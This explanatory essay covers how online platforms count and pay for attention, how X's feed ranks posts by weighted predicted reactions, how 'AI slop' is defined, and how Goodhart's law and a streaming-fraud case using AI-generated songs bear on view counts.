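# Attention as the Measure of Online Content, and What AI-Generated Material Does to It

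## How online attention is counted and paid for

Most large online platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, let people watch, read and post for free and earn most of their money from advertisers. Advertisers buy attention, the time and notice people give to what is on the screen. Platforms can't observe attention directly, so they infer it from behaviour their software can record, such as views, watch time, likes, replies and shares. These recorded actions are collectively called engagement. Engagement largely determines what a video earns. It also helps determine the order of a feed, the stream of posts a platform shows each user.

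Since about 2022, generative AI has let anyone produce text, pictures, songs and video in bulk at almost no cost, and this material competes for the same views as everything else. Some observers blame the practice of paying for attention for a flood of worthless machine-made posts. Others see a deeper loss, arguing that attention counts are ceasing to give people a common measure of what matters. Still others think the alarm is overstated. All of them are arguing about a few counts, which are less straightforward than they seem.

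### What a view is

YouTube is a good example because it documents its counting in some detail. The definitions in the table come from a company post, YouTube (2026), and a YouTube help page for creators, *Understand ad revenue analytics*.

| Count | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Thumbnail impression | A video's still picture appears on someone's screen and the person does nothing with it |
| View | The first frame of the video plays, even if it starts by itself |
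| Engaged view | Someone clicks to watch, or lets the video run past its first seconds |
| Ad impression | One ad appears on a video |
| Monetized playback | Someone watches a video that carries at least one ad |

Watch time is the total time people spend watching. Exposure is the number of times an item reaches people, whether or not they react. No single counter measures it, but thumbnail impressions and views that nobody chose to start each capture part of it.

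Until 24 August 2026, YouTube's public counter for long videos included only what the company now calls engaged views. YouTube had dropped that requirement the year before for Shorts, its brief vertical videos, and Tubefilter (2025), a trade publication, gave a commercial reason for the change. YouTube had been trying to count only people who meant to watch, which made its short videos look weak to advertisers beside those on Instagram and TikTok. Instagram counts every start and every replay of a Reel. TikTok has disclosed less about its method, but its counts are typically higher than those for similar videos elsewhere. A view count therefore depends partly on how the platform defines a view, and counts are not directly comparable between platforms, or even from one year to the next.

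Advertisers get a stricter count for their own ads. According to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, an ad in the Shorts feed counts as a public view as soon as it starts, but as a paid view only when someone clicks it or watches at least ten seconds. The platform does all this counting, and it also sells the ads and pays the creators.

### From a view to a payment

Advertisers look at CPM, the cost of a thousand ad impressions ("mille" is Latin for thousand). Creators look at RPM, their revenue per thousand views. RPM is lower because it is calculated after YouTube takes its share and because it counts every view, including the many that carried no ad. RPM also includes some income besides advertising, such as channel memberships and viewers' tips.

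*A Million Views On YouTube Might Not Pay As Much As You Think* (Stinson, 2026) puts the usual payment for a million views at $2,000 to $4,000, with a median of $2,300, or $2.30 per thousand views. (The article labels the median "per mille", but the figure only makes sense per million.) YouTube pays creators 55% of net ad revenue on long videos, so if the whole $2,300 came from ads on a long video, advertisers must have paid about $4,180, of which YouTube kept about $1,880. In a worked example on YouTube's help page, 5,000 views bring 2,000 ad impressions, since 3,500 of the views carry no ad, 1,000 carry one and 500 carry two. At the same ratio, a million views would bring 400,000 ad impressions, and advertisers would have paid a little over $10 per thousand impressions.

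Ad prices vary widely. Advertisers bid more before holidays, and more for viewers in some countries than in others. The advertiser in YouTube's example pays only $7 for those 2,000 impressions, a CPM of $3.50, which would leave the creator about 77 cents per thousand views. RPM also falls if unmonetized views rise while revenue stays the same, so a quoted rate means little unless one knows which views it counts.

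Shorts work differently, because their ads play between videos and don't belong to any one video. YouTube pools the ad revenue, sets some aside for music licences, and divides the rest among paid creators by their share of engaged views in each country. Each creator keeps 45% of the allotted sum. In YouTube's hypothetical example, a country's Shorts draw 100 million engaged views and £100,000 in ad revenue. A fifth of the videos use one music track, and half the revenue from those goes to music licences, which leaves £90,000 for creators. A creator with a million of the views is allotted 1%, or £900, and keeps £405.

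Actual rates for short video seem to be lower still. Two years after the scheme began in February 2023, six creators who mostly make long videos told Digiday that Shorts consistently paid them less than $0.20 per thousand views, compared with averages of $3 to $6 for their long videos. The gap is wide, though six creators are a small sample. For TikTok, *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of accounts that present China favourably to Americans, used a range of $0.50 to $1.00 from journalists' reports to estimate that the median eligible account earned roughly $400 to $800 a month and the top one $62,000 to $125,000. These accounts are an unusual group, but the estimates give an idea of how unevenly earnings can be spread when payment is per view.

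YouTube also puts 30% of the net revenue from its ad-free Premium subscription into a pool, which it distributes according to watch time and views. Entry to its payment program, which has more than 3 million members, depends on the same measures. From February 2027, a new creator will need 8,000 hours of watch time in a year or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days to join. Creators already in the program will need 10 million Shorts views in 90 days to receive any Shorts revenue.

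Payment depends on some conditions besides volume. YouTube does not pay for views by bots, unedited copies of other people's work, or videos that break its guidelines on what is suitable to appear beside an ad. For videos that meet these conditions, payment does not depend on whether viewers were glad they watched. Advertisers may pay more for one audience than another, but they base the price on the chance of a sale.

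### Generated content and slop

Generated content means text, images, audio or video that an AI model has made wholly or mostly. The boundary is unclear, since many people edit a model's output or use a model to edit their own writing. Unlike "slop", the term doesn't imply a judgment of the content.

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s and later came to mean anything of little value, Fortune (2025) reported when the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made it word of the year. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* traces its use for AI output back to at least 2022. O'Toole (2024) collected early printed examples in *Word: Slop*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, including a January 2024 Rolling Stone article that called "synthetic information" a fancy term for AI-generated slop. In May 2024, a writer known online as deepfates wrote that "slop" was becoming for AI content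 what "spam" had become for email. The programmer Simon Willison repeated the comparison a day or two later and made it widely known.

Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, says that not all AI output is slop, just as not all promotional email is spam. He applies the word to content that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". Merriam-Webster defines slop as low-quality digital content, usually produced in quantity, by means of AI, and does not mention whether anyone asked for it. MINT Research's *AI Slop*, a literature review, finds this split throughout the discussion, where some definitions are objections to a kind of content and others to a way of treating people. It adds that "low quality" is itself a value judgment, so the dictionary's wording is less neutral than it sounds.

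On 5 March 2026 Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together 20 people from platforms, AI companies, universities, journalism and advocacy to discuss AI slop, but they did not agree on a definition. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) reports that the most persistent disagreements concerned concepts more than facts. Some participants wanted a neutral term because a pejorative one obscures the value that some material has for its makers and viewers. A possible example is Italian Brainrot, a 2025 craze for absurd characters such as a ballerina with a cappuccino cup for a head, which fans remixed partly as a parody of AI content. One breakout group placed slop in the middle of a funnel, between benign uses of AI and deliberate abuse such as scams. Others replied that the word was already used too broadly for that, for example to describe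 careless office documents, which no algorithm distributes.

*A tentative taxonomy of AI slop* (Mantzarlis, 2025), from *The Indicator*, a publication that investigates online deception, sorts slop by its form and its maker's goal without trying to settle exactly what counts as slop. Mantzarlis, the publication's co-founder, feared that the word would become an all-purpose insult, as "fake news" did after starting as a label for fabricated stories. In his taxonomy, expressive slop is openly artificial, while deceptive slop does not signal that a machine made it. The maker's goal may be social and political or economic. The videos that Iranian diplomatic accounts posted in 2026, with Donald Trump as a comic-book villain, look expressive and political. A generated clip of a fictitious coup in France, which drew 12 million views on Facebook, looks deceptive and economic, because the teenager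 in Burkina Faso who posted it had reportedly shown little interest in politics before. That classification depends on knowing something about the teenager. Weedon and colleagues note that intent is hard to discern at scale. Moderators with a queue of posts to clear will seldom have such background on the people who posted them.

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) examined the writing itself, regardless of who or what made it. They asked 19 people who work on language, journalism or philosophy what makes a text slop, and grouped the answers under three headings: how useful the information is (whether it is relevant and whether there is enough of it for the length), how accurate and fairly framed it is, and how well the text is written. Professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, said whether each was slop,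 and marked the faulty passages.

The editors often marked the same passages. For each pair of editors, between 64% and 80% of the marked passages in the articles overlapped. But they hardly agreed on whether a text was slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa looks worse when one answer is much rarer than the other, but a second statistic that allows for this reached only 0.21 at best. Agreement was somewhat better on news alone. Even so, the more faults the editors marked in a text, the more likely they were to call it slop. The faults that mattered most were irrelevance, padding and poor style in news, and factual errors and bad structure in answers to queries.

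Given this record, it is safest to use "slop" for generated content that people see as low in effort and quality, usually made in volume to draw attention. The definition refers to how people see the content because careful readers disagreed even when given the same instructions.

### Quality, and three claims that run together

From here on, "quality" means the worth of a piece of content to the person who receives it, as that person would judge it on reflection and knowing the relevant facts. For text, the three headings of Shaib and colleagues are a reasonable list of what goes into that judgment. Entertainment has its own standards, and a joke can be worth a great deal without containing any information.

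No platform measures this directly. People make the judgment in their heads, often well after they have closed the app, and a platform could learn of it only by asking them. It could hardly do that for most of the more than 200 billion daily views that YouTube reports for Shorts alone. Automated judging has not solved the problem. When Shaib and colleagues gave their guide to three language models from 2025, the models labelled 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third, and the models agreed with the editors no better than chance. Newer models may well do better, but they would still have no settled standard to match, because the editors did not share one. Platforms therefore rely on proxies, quantities they can measure in place of the one that matters, and engagement is the most readily available.

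Complaints about AI content often merge three claims that call for different evidence: that a machine made it, that it is poor, and that it is false. The first is a question of fact about how it was produced, the second is a judgment of worth, and the third requires checking it against the world. Any one of these can be true without the others. The editors' material included news articles written by people, and Shaib and colleagues point out that human prose can read as slop too. Mantzarlis argues that most slop is not misinformation because it typically does not present itself as genuine. "Shrimp Jesus", the half-crustacean Christ of a 2024 Facebook craze, does not need debunking, for example. Weedon and colleagues describe how news organisations in Venezuela, after the disputed election of 2024, had AI-generated presenters read out human reporters' work to shield the reporters from arrest.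 An authentic photograph with a misleading caption can deceive as well as any deepfake, and no test for AI would catch it.

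## How a feed scores a post

Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders a user's feed by how likely that user is to react to each post. The best-documented example is X, formerly Twitter. In March 2023 it released much of the code behind For You, the default feed in its app, along with the formula for weighing different kinds of reactions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that year for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major platform had published such a formula before.

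X has since rebuilt the system. In January 2026 it released new code but withheld the weights, as the trade publication PPC Land (2026) noted. It published the weights on 13 August, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

### From a few thousand posts to 35

X can't run its main model on every recent post each time someone opens the app, so it first gathers a pool of candidates. Li and Gao (2026), who rebuilt part of the 2023 system for *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that its pool held about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. The current pool holds a few thousand, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August code.

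According to the notes X (2026) published with its May release, the feed draws mainly on a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows and a search through everyone else's posts. For the search, one neural network turns the user's characteristics and past engagement into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The system then discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts or with words the user has muted.

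The remaining posts go to the ranking model, which estimates how likely the user is to react to each one in various ways. In 2023 this model used several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement. Its replacement is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The new model learns from sequences of what users liked, answered and shared, and X says it has removed every hand-designed feature. The May notes list 15 predicted reactions, from liking a post to reporting it. People who have read the later code have counted between 31 and about 60.

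The system then combines the predictions into one score by multiplying each probability by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the probability that the user replies and w₁ the weight X has given to replies. X gives positive weights to reactions it takes as a good sign and negative weights to those it takes as a bad sign, such as muting the author. The 2023 and 2026 systems both use this sum.

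According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code then multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author. It multiplies an author's second post in the same batch by 0.625 and the third by about 0.44, and the multiplier never falls below 0.25. It can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th place, which gives newcomers some chance of an audience. The system then selects 50 posts, checks whether X's rules allow it to show them, and delivers 35. The software that inserts ads can still reorder these posts to keep ads away from unsuitable posts.

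### What the weights mean

The table compares some of the 2023 weights with those of August 2026. The older figures are from Li and Gao, except those for negative reactions, which are from PostEverywhere, a software vendor. The newer figures are from *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), an agency's transcription of the code.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
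|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Quote (a repost with a comment) | none | 5.0 |
| Copying the post's link | none | 20.0 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback except reports) | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | (included above) | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

Published figures for the 2023 reply weight differ. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an early analysis from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, valued a reply at 27 reposts rather than 13.5. Narayanan mentions that the company had already changed the published file once by the time he wrote, which may explain the difference.

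Each weight in the table multiplies the predicted probability that one particular user will do something, and no term in the sum counts reports or likes that a post has already received. After the August release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. According to a comment in the code, the weights also allow for how often people do each thing. People rarely copy a link or report a post, so the predicted probabilities are tiny and would hardly affect the score without a large weight. The weight of 20 on copying a link therefore partly reflects how rarely people do it, and doesn't show that X values a copied link 40 times as much as a like.

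The 2023 formula seemed to leave out passive signals such as pausing over a post. Narayanan was glad of this, because rewarding such signals would promote trashy material that people can't help staring at. The 2026 system does predict how long the user will spend on a post and gives each second a weight of 0.004, so a post can now score higher when people look at it without doing anything else.

### A worked example

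Suppose two posts compete for a place in one person's feed. Post A is a few lines of text that invite a reply, and post B is a generated picture of an animal. The model estimates that this person has a 2% chance of replying to A, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 5% chance of liking it. For B the chances are 0.5%, 3% and 20%. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out other reactions for now.

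| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, 2023 weights | 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.270 | 1.0 × 0.01 = 0.010 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | **0.305** |
| Post B, 2023 weights | 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.068 | 1.0 × 0.03 = 0.030 | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.100 | **0.198** |
| Post A, August 2026 | 5.0 × 0.02 = 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.025 | **0.135** |
| Post B, August 2026 | 5.0 × 0.005 = 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.100 | **0.155** |

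Under the 2023 weights, A scores much higher than B, almost entirely because of the replies it might get. Under the August 2026 weights, B scores higher, although the posts and the person are the same. The two would tie at a reply weight of about 6.3.

But B's lead is only 0.020, and the terms left out could easily reverse it. If the person's chance of marking B "not interested" were about 1 in 2,200 higher than for A, the lead would be gone. An extra 1-in-1,000 chance that the person copies A's link would also erase it. Viewing time could instead favor B. Assuming the published weight is accurate, B's lead would double if the person looked at its picture for five seconds longer than at A's text.

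The score also depends on whom the person follows. If the person follows A's author but not B's, the 0.75 multiplier cuts B to 0.116 and A again ranks higher. B would then need more than a 25% chance of a like to outscore A. If the person and A's author follow each other, X raises the reply weight for A from 5 to 20, and A scores 0.435. A generated picture from a stranger therefore starts at a disadvantage to posts from friends, but the same discount applies to any stranger's post, however much work went into it.

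X keeps adjusting these weights. Mick, a user who goes through each release of the code with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. If the reply and repost weights haven't changed, the new like weight alone would widen B's lead from 0.020 to about 0.051.

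The example exaggerates the effect of the August weights because its two posts are near-opposites. Li and Gao applied both sets of weights to posts about the 2024 US election and found almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is probably partly because posts that draw many replies also tend to draw many likes. They used a ranker they built themselves that predicts only four reactions, so their result isolates the effect of changing a few weights. It can't show how X's new model or the many added terms affected the real feed.

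### Why likes can stand in for replies

B can score higher than A with a quarter of A's chance of a reply because a weighted sum lets any reaction make up for any other at a fixed rate. In 2023, one extra percentage point on the chance of a reply counted the same as 27 extra points on the chance of a like. In August 2026, it counted the same as 10. Li and Gao call this substitution between reactions engagement fungibility. They prove that any scoring rule with fixed exchange rates between reactions ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so changing the weights changes the rates but still lets one reaction make up for another. They also simulate rules in which likes count for less when a post is unlikely to get replies.

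The distinction between a reply and a like matters because a reply usually requires someone to read the post and write something, while a like takes one tap. But effort is an imperfect guide to a post's worth, because people reply when they are furious as well as when they are interested, and the formula gives both replies the same weight. A Stanford-led audit described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) found that X's feed treats outrage as interest.

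### What other platforms add up

YouTube, Facebook and TikTok have not published their formulas in anything like this detail. Public knowledge of them comes from company statements and leaked documents, some several years old.

In 2012 YouTube began to favour watch time over clicks in its recommendations and search results. A misleading title or thumbnail can win a click from someone who leaves a few seconds later, which adds little watch time. But people also spend long stretches on videos they later regret, so YouTube began to ask some viewers in surveys to give videos they had watched one to five stars. In a 2021 blog post the company said that it counts time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time". This is closer to measuring quality than counting views is, but most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube predicts their ratings with a model trained on the answers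 it has.

Facebook announced in January 2018 that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning mainly exchanges between friends and family. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal used leaked documents to report the internal points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment or reshare 30, with further multipliers for how close the people were. If replies count as significant comments, post A above would score 0.70 and post B 0.50 on these points.

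Facebook also revised its weights repeatedly. In an analysis summarized in *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, the Washington Post found that from 2017 Facebook had valued each emoji reaction, including the angry face, at five likes, and that by September 2020 it had cut the angry face's value to zero.

For TikTok, the New York Times obtained an internal document in 2021 with a simplified version of the scoring equation:

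Score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P stands for a predicted probability, E for an expected amount and V for the value that TikTok assigns to each. The equation is the same sort of sum as X's, with playing time as one of the main terms. The article did not give the values, so we can't tell how much playing time counts compared with a comment. Depending on those values, a short generated clip that people watch to the end without commenting could score well or badly.

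The platforms also let users influence the ranking directly. On Facebook, clicking "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily raises or lowers the score of a post and others like it, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. Narayanan writes that X weights negative feedback heavily, so people can improve their feeds by spending some time marking what they don't want.

### What the score leaves out

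X's score for a post depends partly on who posted it. In 2023 the company multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Foreground Digital's list of multipliers in the August 2026 code has no such boost, but the score still depends on whether the user follows the author. None of the published terms depends on whether a person or an AI model made the post, or on whether the post is true. Before the adjustments for the author, an eyewitness photograph and a generated fake get the same score if their predicted reactions are the same.

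Such differences can affect the score indirectly. If someone often marks generated pictures "not interested", the model may learn to predict that reaction to the next one and rank it lower. In the same way, someone who usually likes them will see more of them.

X uses separate systems for other judgments. Its May notes describe classifiers that detect spam, sort posts into categories and enforce the platform's policies, and a final filter that removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. The August code can show a post, hide it behind a warning that the user can tap through, or drop it. These checks are stricter for strangers' posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that don't apply when the user follows the author, because a sensitive spam filter would otherwise hide posts that people asked to see.

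Mick reports that one of X's labels, an automatic one called "llm slop" (LLM stands for large language model), targets AI-written replies under posts from big accounts and lasts for 30 days. Large accounts are exempt, and some replies within a conversation have also been exempt since late November. The label applies to replies, so it would not affect an original post such as the animal picture.

X has also started to label posts that fish for reactions. This is a common form of gaming, meaning effort that raises engagement without improving the content for the user. According to X's description of one label, predicted replies no longer count towards the score of a post that carries it, and similar labels cover shares and clicks. If post A received this label for begging for replies, its score would fall from 0.135 to 0.035, well below that of the animal picture. The public code leaves out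 one of the switches that control these labels, so Mick could not confirm that the change was already in force.

Feeds do less to check whether a post is true. X's May notes do not list falsehood as a ground for removal, though the policy classifiers might catch some false posts. Meta tells Facebook users they can report posts they think are false news, but this depends on someone seeing the post and doubting it.

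## The argument that attention became the common measure and is losing that role

Advertisers, creators and ranking systems all rely on counts of what people watched, tapped or typed. Several writers have argued that attention, as recorded by these counts, is now a common measure across much of public life, as money is in trade. A newer worry is that the counts no longer mean the same thing to everyone who uses them. The two claims have different origins, and the first is much older than generative AI.

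### From a scarce resource to a currency

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, supplied the premise in 1971. He wrote that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He thought people therefore had to allocate their attention carefully, but engineers kept building systems that supplied more information when people needed systems that filtered it out.

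Georg Franck, then working on urban economics, added that people also want to receive attention. In *Vanity Fairs*, Franck (2020) recalls developing this idea with his sister, a linguist, for a 1986 paper on how people take turns in conversation. Each speaker gives the other attention and hopes to receive some in return. He called attention "the new currency" in the title of a 1989 essay and published a book on the subject in 1998. Electra's *attention economy curiosity economy* summarizes his early work as describing attention that circulates like a currency, with the mass media as its banks. Franck's *The economy of attention* (2019) compares celebrity to a stock exchange, where circulation figures, ratings, likes and visits show how much attention each person has accumulated. People who already have a lot attract more, much as capital earns interest.

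In *The Attention Economy and the Net*, the writer Michael Goldhaber (1997) pointed out that the net already held far more information than anyone could use, so a desire for information could not explain why people kept adding to it. He concluded that people post because they want attention. Attention is scarce because a person can give it fully to only about one other person at a time, and there is no obvious limit to how much of it someone might want. In *Attention Shoppers*, an essay for Wired the same year, he predicted that the flow of attention would eventually replace the flow of money altogether. Rishab Aiyer Ghosh replied in *Economics is dead. Long live economics!* that Goldhaber had something valuable to say about trade online but was too quick to declare ordinary economics irrelevant.

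So far Ghosh's side of that exchange has held up better, since creators still turn their views into dollars. Heitmayer (2024), in *The Second Wave of Attention Economics*, argues that attention could one day play the role money plays now, but concedes that nobody can save it for later. A view lasts a few seconds, but social media added a public counter that records it, and anyone can compare the counts of different videos. The claim that attention became a common measure is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it became a kind of money.

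Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, covers the commercial side of this history in *The Attention Merchants* (2016). He begins with Benjamin Day, who in 1833 sold the New York Sun for a penny when other papers cost six cents. Day lost money on each copy and made up the loss by selling his readers' attention to advertisers. Wu then traces the sale of attention through radio and television to Google and Facebook.

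Chris Hayes, an American cable news host, extends the argument to politics in *The Sirens' Call* (2025). He compares the sale of attention to the sale of labour in the industrial age, because both put a market price on part of a person's life. He argues that attention is easier to grab than to hold, because people turn towards a loud noise before they have decided to. In public debate, this favours politicians who can draw any kind of attention, even hostile, over those who try to persuade, and his main example is Donald Trump.

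### One count with many uses

Together, these texts suggest how a single kind of number came to matter to so many people. Advertisers need a basis for payment, and platforms can supply counts of views and ad impressions. Platforms order their feeds by predicted reactions and pay creators by views or watch time, so creators watch the same figures closely. Editors who depend on platforms for readers can see which stories draw traffic and commission more like them. Because the counts are public, viewers also take them as a sign of what other people find worth watching.

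All these people have other standards, such as an editor's news judgement or a teacher's sense of what a student should read. But those standards are slow to apply and hard to compare, while a view count is instant and puts a sermon and a football clip on the same scale. Anyone who ignores view counts risks losing income and exposure to someone who doesn't. According to this argument, the count displaces other standards even among people who don't think much of it.

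The steps about advertising, feeds and pay are well documented. The effect on editors and audiences is harder to measure, but it began before social media. *Die „Ökonomie der Aufmerksamkeit“ als heuristische Kategorie*, an article on media history, describes how the mass media's need to know their audiences created an industry for measuring attention. The industry's polling methods then shaped how people pictured their own society. The article also criticizes Franck and others for leaving out the influence of the people who run the media. Platform companies have that kind of influence too. X decides how much a reply is worth and YouTube decides what counts as a view, so the common measure depends partly on company policy.

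Calling attention "one count" is also a simplification, since X weighs dozens of predicted reactions and YouTube has several kinds of view. Attention has not fully displaced other measures either, as prizes, subscriptions and school reading lists still reward other things.

### When the measure becomes a target

The best-known reason to expect the measure to fail is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the version most people quote, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. The examples in the table apply them to views.

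| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for luck | The most-viewed video of the week is partly the one that happened to start well |
| Extremal | A link that holds in the normal range breaks down at the extremes | Longer watch time usually suggests interest, but a ten-hour loop may be playing to someone asleep |
| Causal | Someone raises the measure by a route that doesn't affect the goal | Autoplay adds views without making anyone keener on the video |
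| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the measure | A creator writes a misleading title or buys views |

Only the adversarial variant requires anyone to game the system, so the regressional one would affect even a perfectly honest platform. Generated content matters most for the adversarial variant, because it lets one person try thousands of titles or pictures and keep whatever works. How far that goes depends on how much effort gaming takes compared with making something good, which researchers study using formal models of competition between creators.

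Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to get worse once it becomes a target, but it can't be used to predict how much worse. Platforms also change their measures in response, as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to watch time and later added surveys. Each change partly fixed the measure and gave creators a new target.

### Michael Smith's fake audience

Faking the audience is the most direct way to corrupt a count. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, did this from 2017 to 2024 on services including Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. He bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to open accounts under invented names. He paid for the accounts with debit cards in false names and used family plans because they cost less per listener. Scripts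 on rented cloud computers played his songs continuously, and he disguised the connections so that the accounts wouldn't all seem to come from his home. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of his streaming income. He had 52 cloud accounts with 20 bots each, or 1,040 bots. Each could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams. At half a cent per stream, he expected $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

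But he didn't have enough songs. A single track with a billion plays would have alerted the services, and his own catalogue was small. "We need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams," he wrote to two associates in October 2018. By then he had begun working with the head of an AI music company, who agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month in return for at least 15% of the revenue. The supplier called the product "instant music". Smith gave the files randomly generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to invented artists such as "Calorie Event". (The indictment suggests that spreading a billion plays over tens of thousands of songs would leave each with only a couple of plays, but over 50,000 songs it would be 20,000 each.)

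By June 2019 Smith reported making about $110,000 a month. His bots made 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026), about four times the rate he had planned in 2017. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or 0.3 cents per stream.

In March 2018, a distributor questioned one of Smith's songs, and by October it planned to remove all his releases after several services reported abuse. In 2019, a streaming service concluded that he had committed fraud. He denied everything each time and continued for about five more years.

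The indictment alleged that Smith took in more than $10 million. He pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (AllHipHop, *Man Pleads Guilty To Ripping Off $8 Million*). On 6 October a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had sought nearly four years. Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026) calls it the first conviction of its kind in the United States, though Denmark had already prosecuted someone for streaming fraud.

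Streaming services generally pay a fixed share of their revenue into a pool and divide it by streams, so every dollar that went to Smith came out of other people's royalties. His lawyers argued that the scheme had little effect on any musician. The loss to each was probably too small to notice, which may help explain how the scheme lasted so long. It is probably not the only one, since the streaming service Deezer says that most plays of fully AI-generated tracks on its service are fraudulent.

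AI played a limited part in Smith's scheme. The fake listeners were ordinary scripts, and he was running them before he had any AI-generated songs. The songs let him scale up without attracting notice. Because he kept each song's play count low, few people can have been misled about which music was popular. He distorted how the money was divided much more than he distorted the charts. Someone who buys plays to look popular has to concentrate them on a few tracks instead.

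### How much a high count still says

A simplified example shows the effect of that second kind of fraud. Suppose a site has 1,000 videos, of which 100 have a million human views each and the other 900 have 100,000 each. The makers of some of the less-watched videos then buy 900,000 automated views for each one, so that those videos also show a million views.

| Videos with bought views | Fake share of all views | Chance that a video showing a million views earned them | Average human views behind a count of a million |
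|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 45 | 18% | 69% | 721,000 |
| 90 | 30% | 53% | 574,000 |
| 180 | 46% | 36% | 421,000 |
| 450 | 68% | 18% | 264,000 |
| 900 | 81% | 10% | 190,000 |

When 30% of all views are fake, a video showing a million views is only slightly more likely than not to have a million human plays. The count still helps compare videos even when 68% of views are fake, since a video showing a million then has on average 2.6 times as many human views as one showing 100,000. It becomes useless for telling videos apart only in the last row, where every video shows a million.

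A noisy measure should still change someone's estimate, though by less than before. A measure is lost when it should no longer change the estimate at all. The total amount of fraud isn't enough to tell whether a count is noisy or lost. If bots had inflated all 1,000 videos in the same proportion, 81% of views would still be fake, but the count would be as good a guide to relative popularity as ever.

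The table assumes that people know how much fraud there is. Viewers generally don't, so they can't tell which row applies. They may keep trusting a count that has become mostly noise, or dismiss one that is mostly accurate, and an honest creator has no easy way to prove that the audience was real.

### Different views and different feeds

Counts can also stop being comparable even when every viewer is genuine, as happened when YouTube switched its public counter for long videos from engaged views to all starts. Suppose one video is started a million times and 70% of viewers stay past the first seconds, while another is started 1.2 million times and 50% stay. The second video has more starts, but the first has more engaged views, 700,000 to 600,000. There is no fixed ratio for converting one count into the other, because the share of viewers who stay differs from video to video.

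This is a problem for anyone comparing platforms or years, but much of it can be fixed. Someone who knows the definition can interpret the number, and YouTube publishes its definitions and gives creators a separate count of engaged views.

Personal feeds create another problem, because even an accurate view count may be a very poor guide to what a person's neighbours or colleagues have seen. When a newspaper printed one front page, its readers could assume that other readers had seen the same headlines. A feed ranks posts separately for each user, so someone can use a platform heavily and never come across a video with 50 million views.

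A video's view count also depends on how widely the platform showed it. If two videos each have a million views, but one appeared on 2 million screens and the other on 20 million, people were far more likely to watch the first when they had the chance. The public counter doesn't show this difference. Heitmayer describes a loop on YouTube in which each view adds to the count, and the count influences how many other people YouTube suggests the video to. Where that happens, a high count reflects the platform's earlier choices as well as the audience's. X's published formula has no term for the likes a post has already received, so the loop isn't equally direct on every platform.

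Magazines and cable television had fragmented audiences before feeds existed, and advertisers still compared the sizes of those audiences. Personal ranking weakens the inference from "many people watched this" to "this is something we have in common", but ads can still be priced by audience size without that inference.

### Rewards that ignore how the work was made

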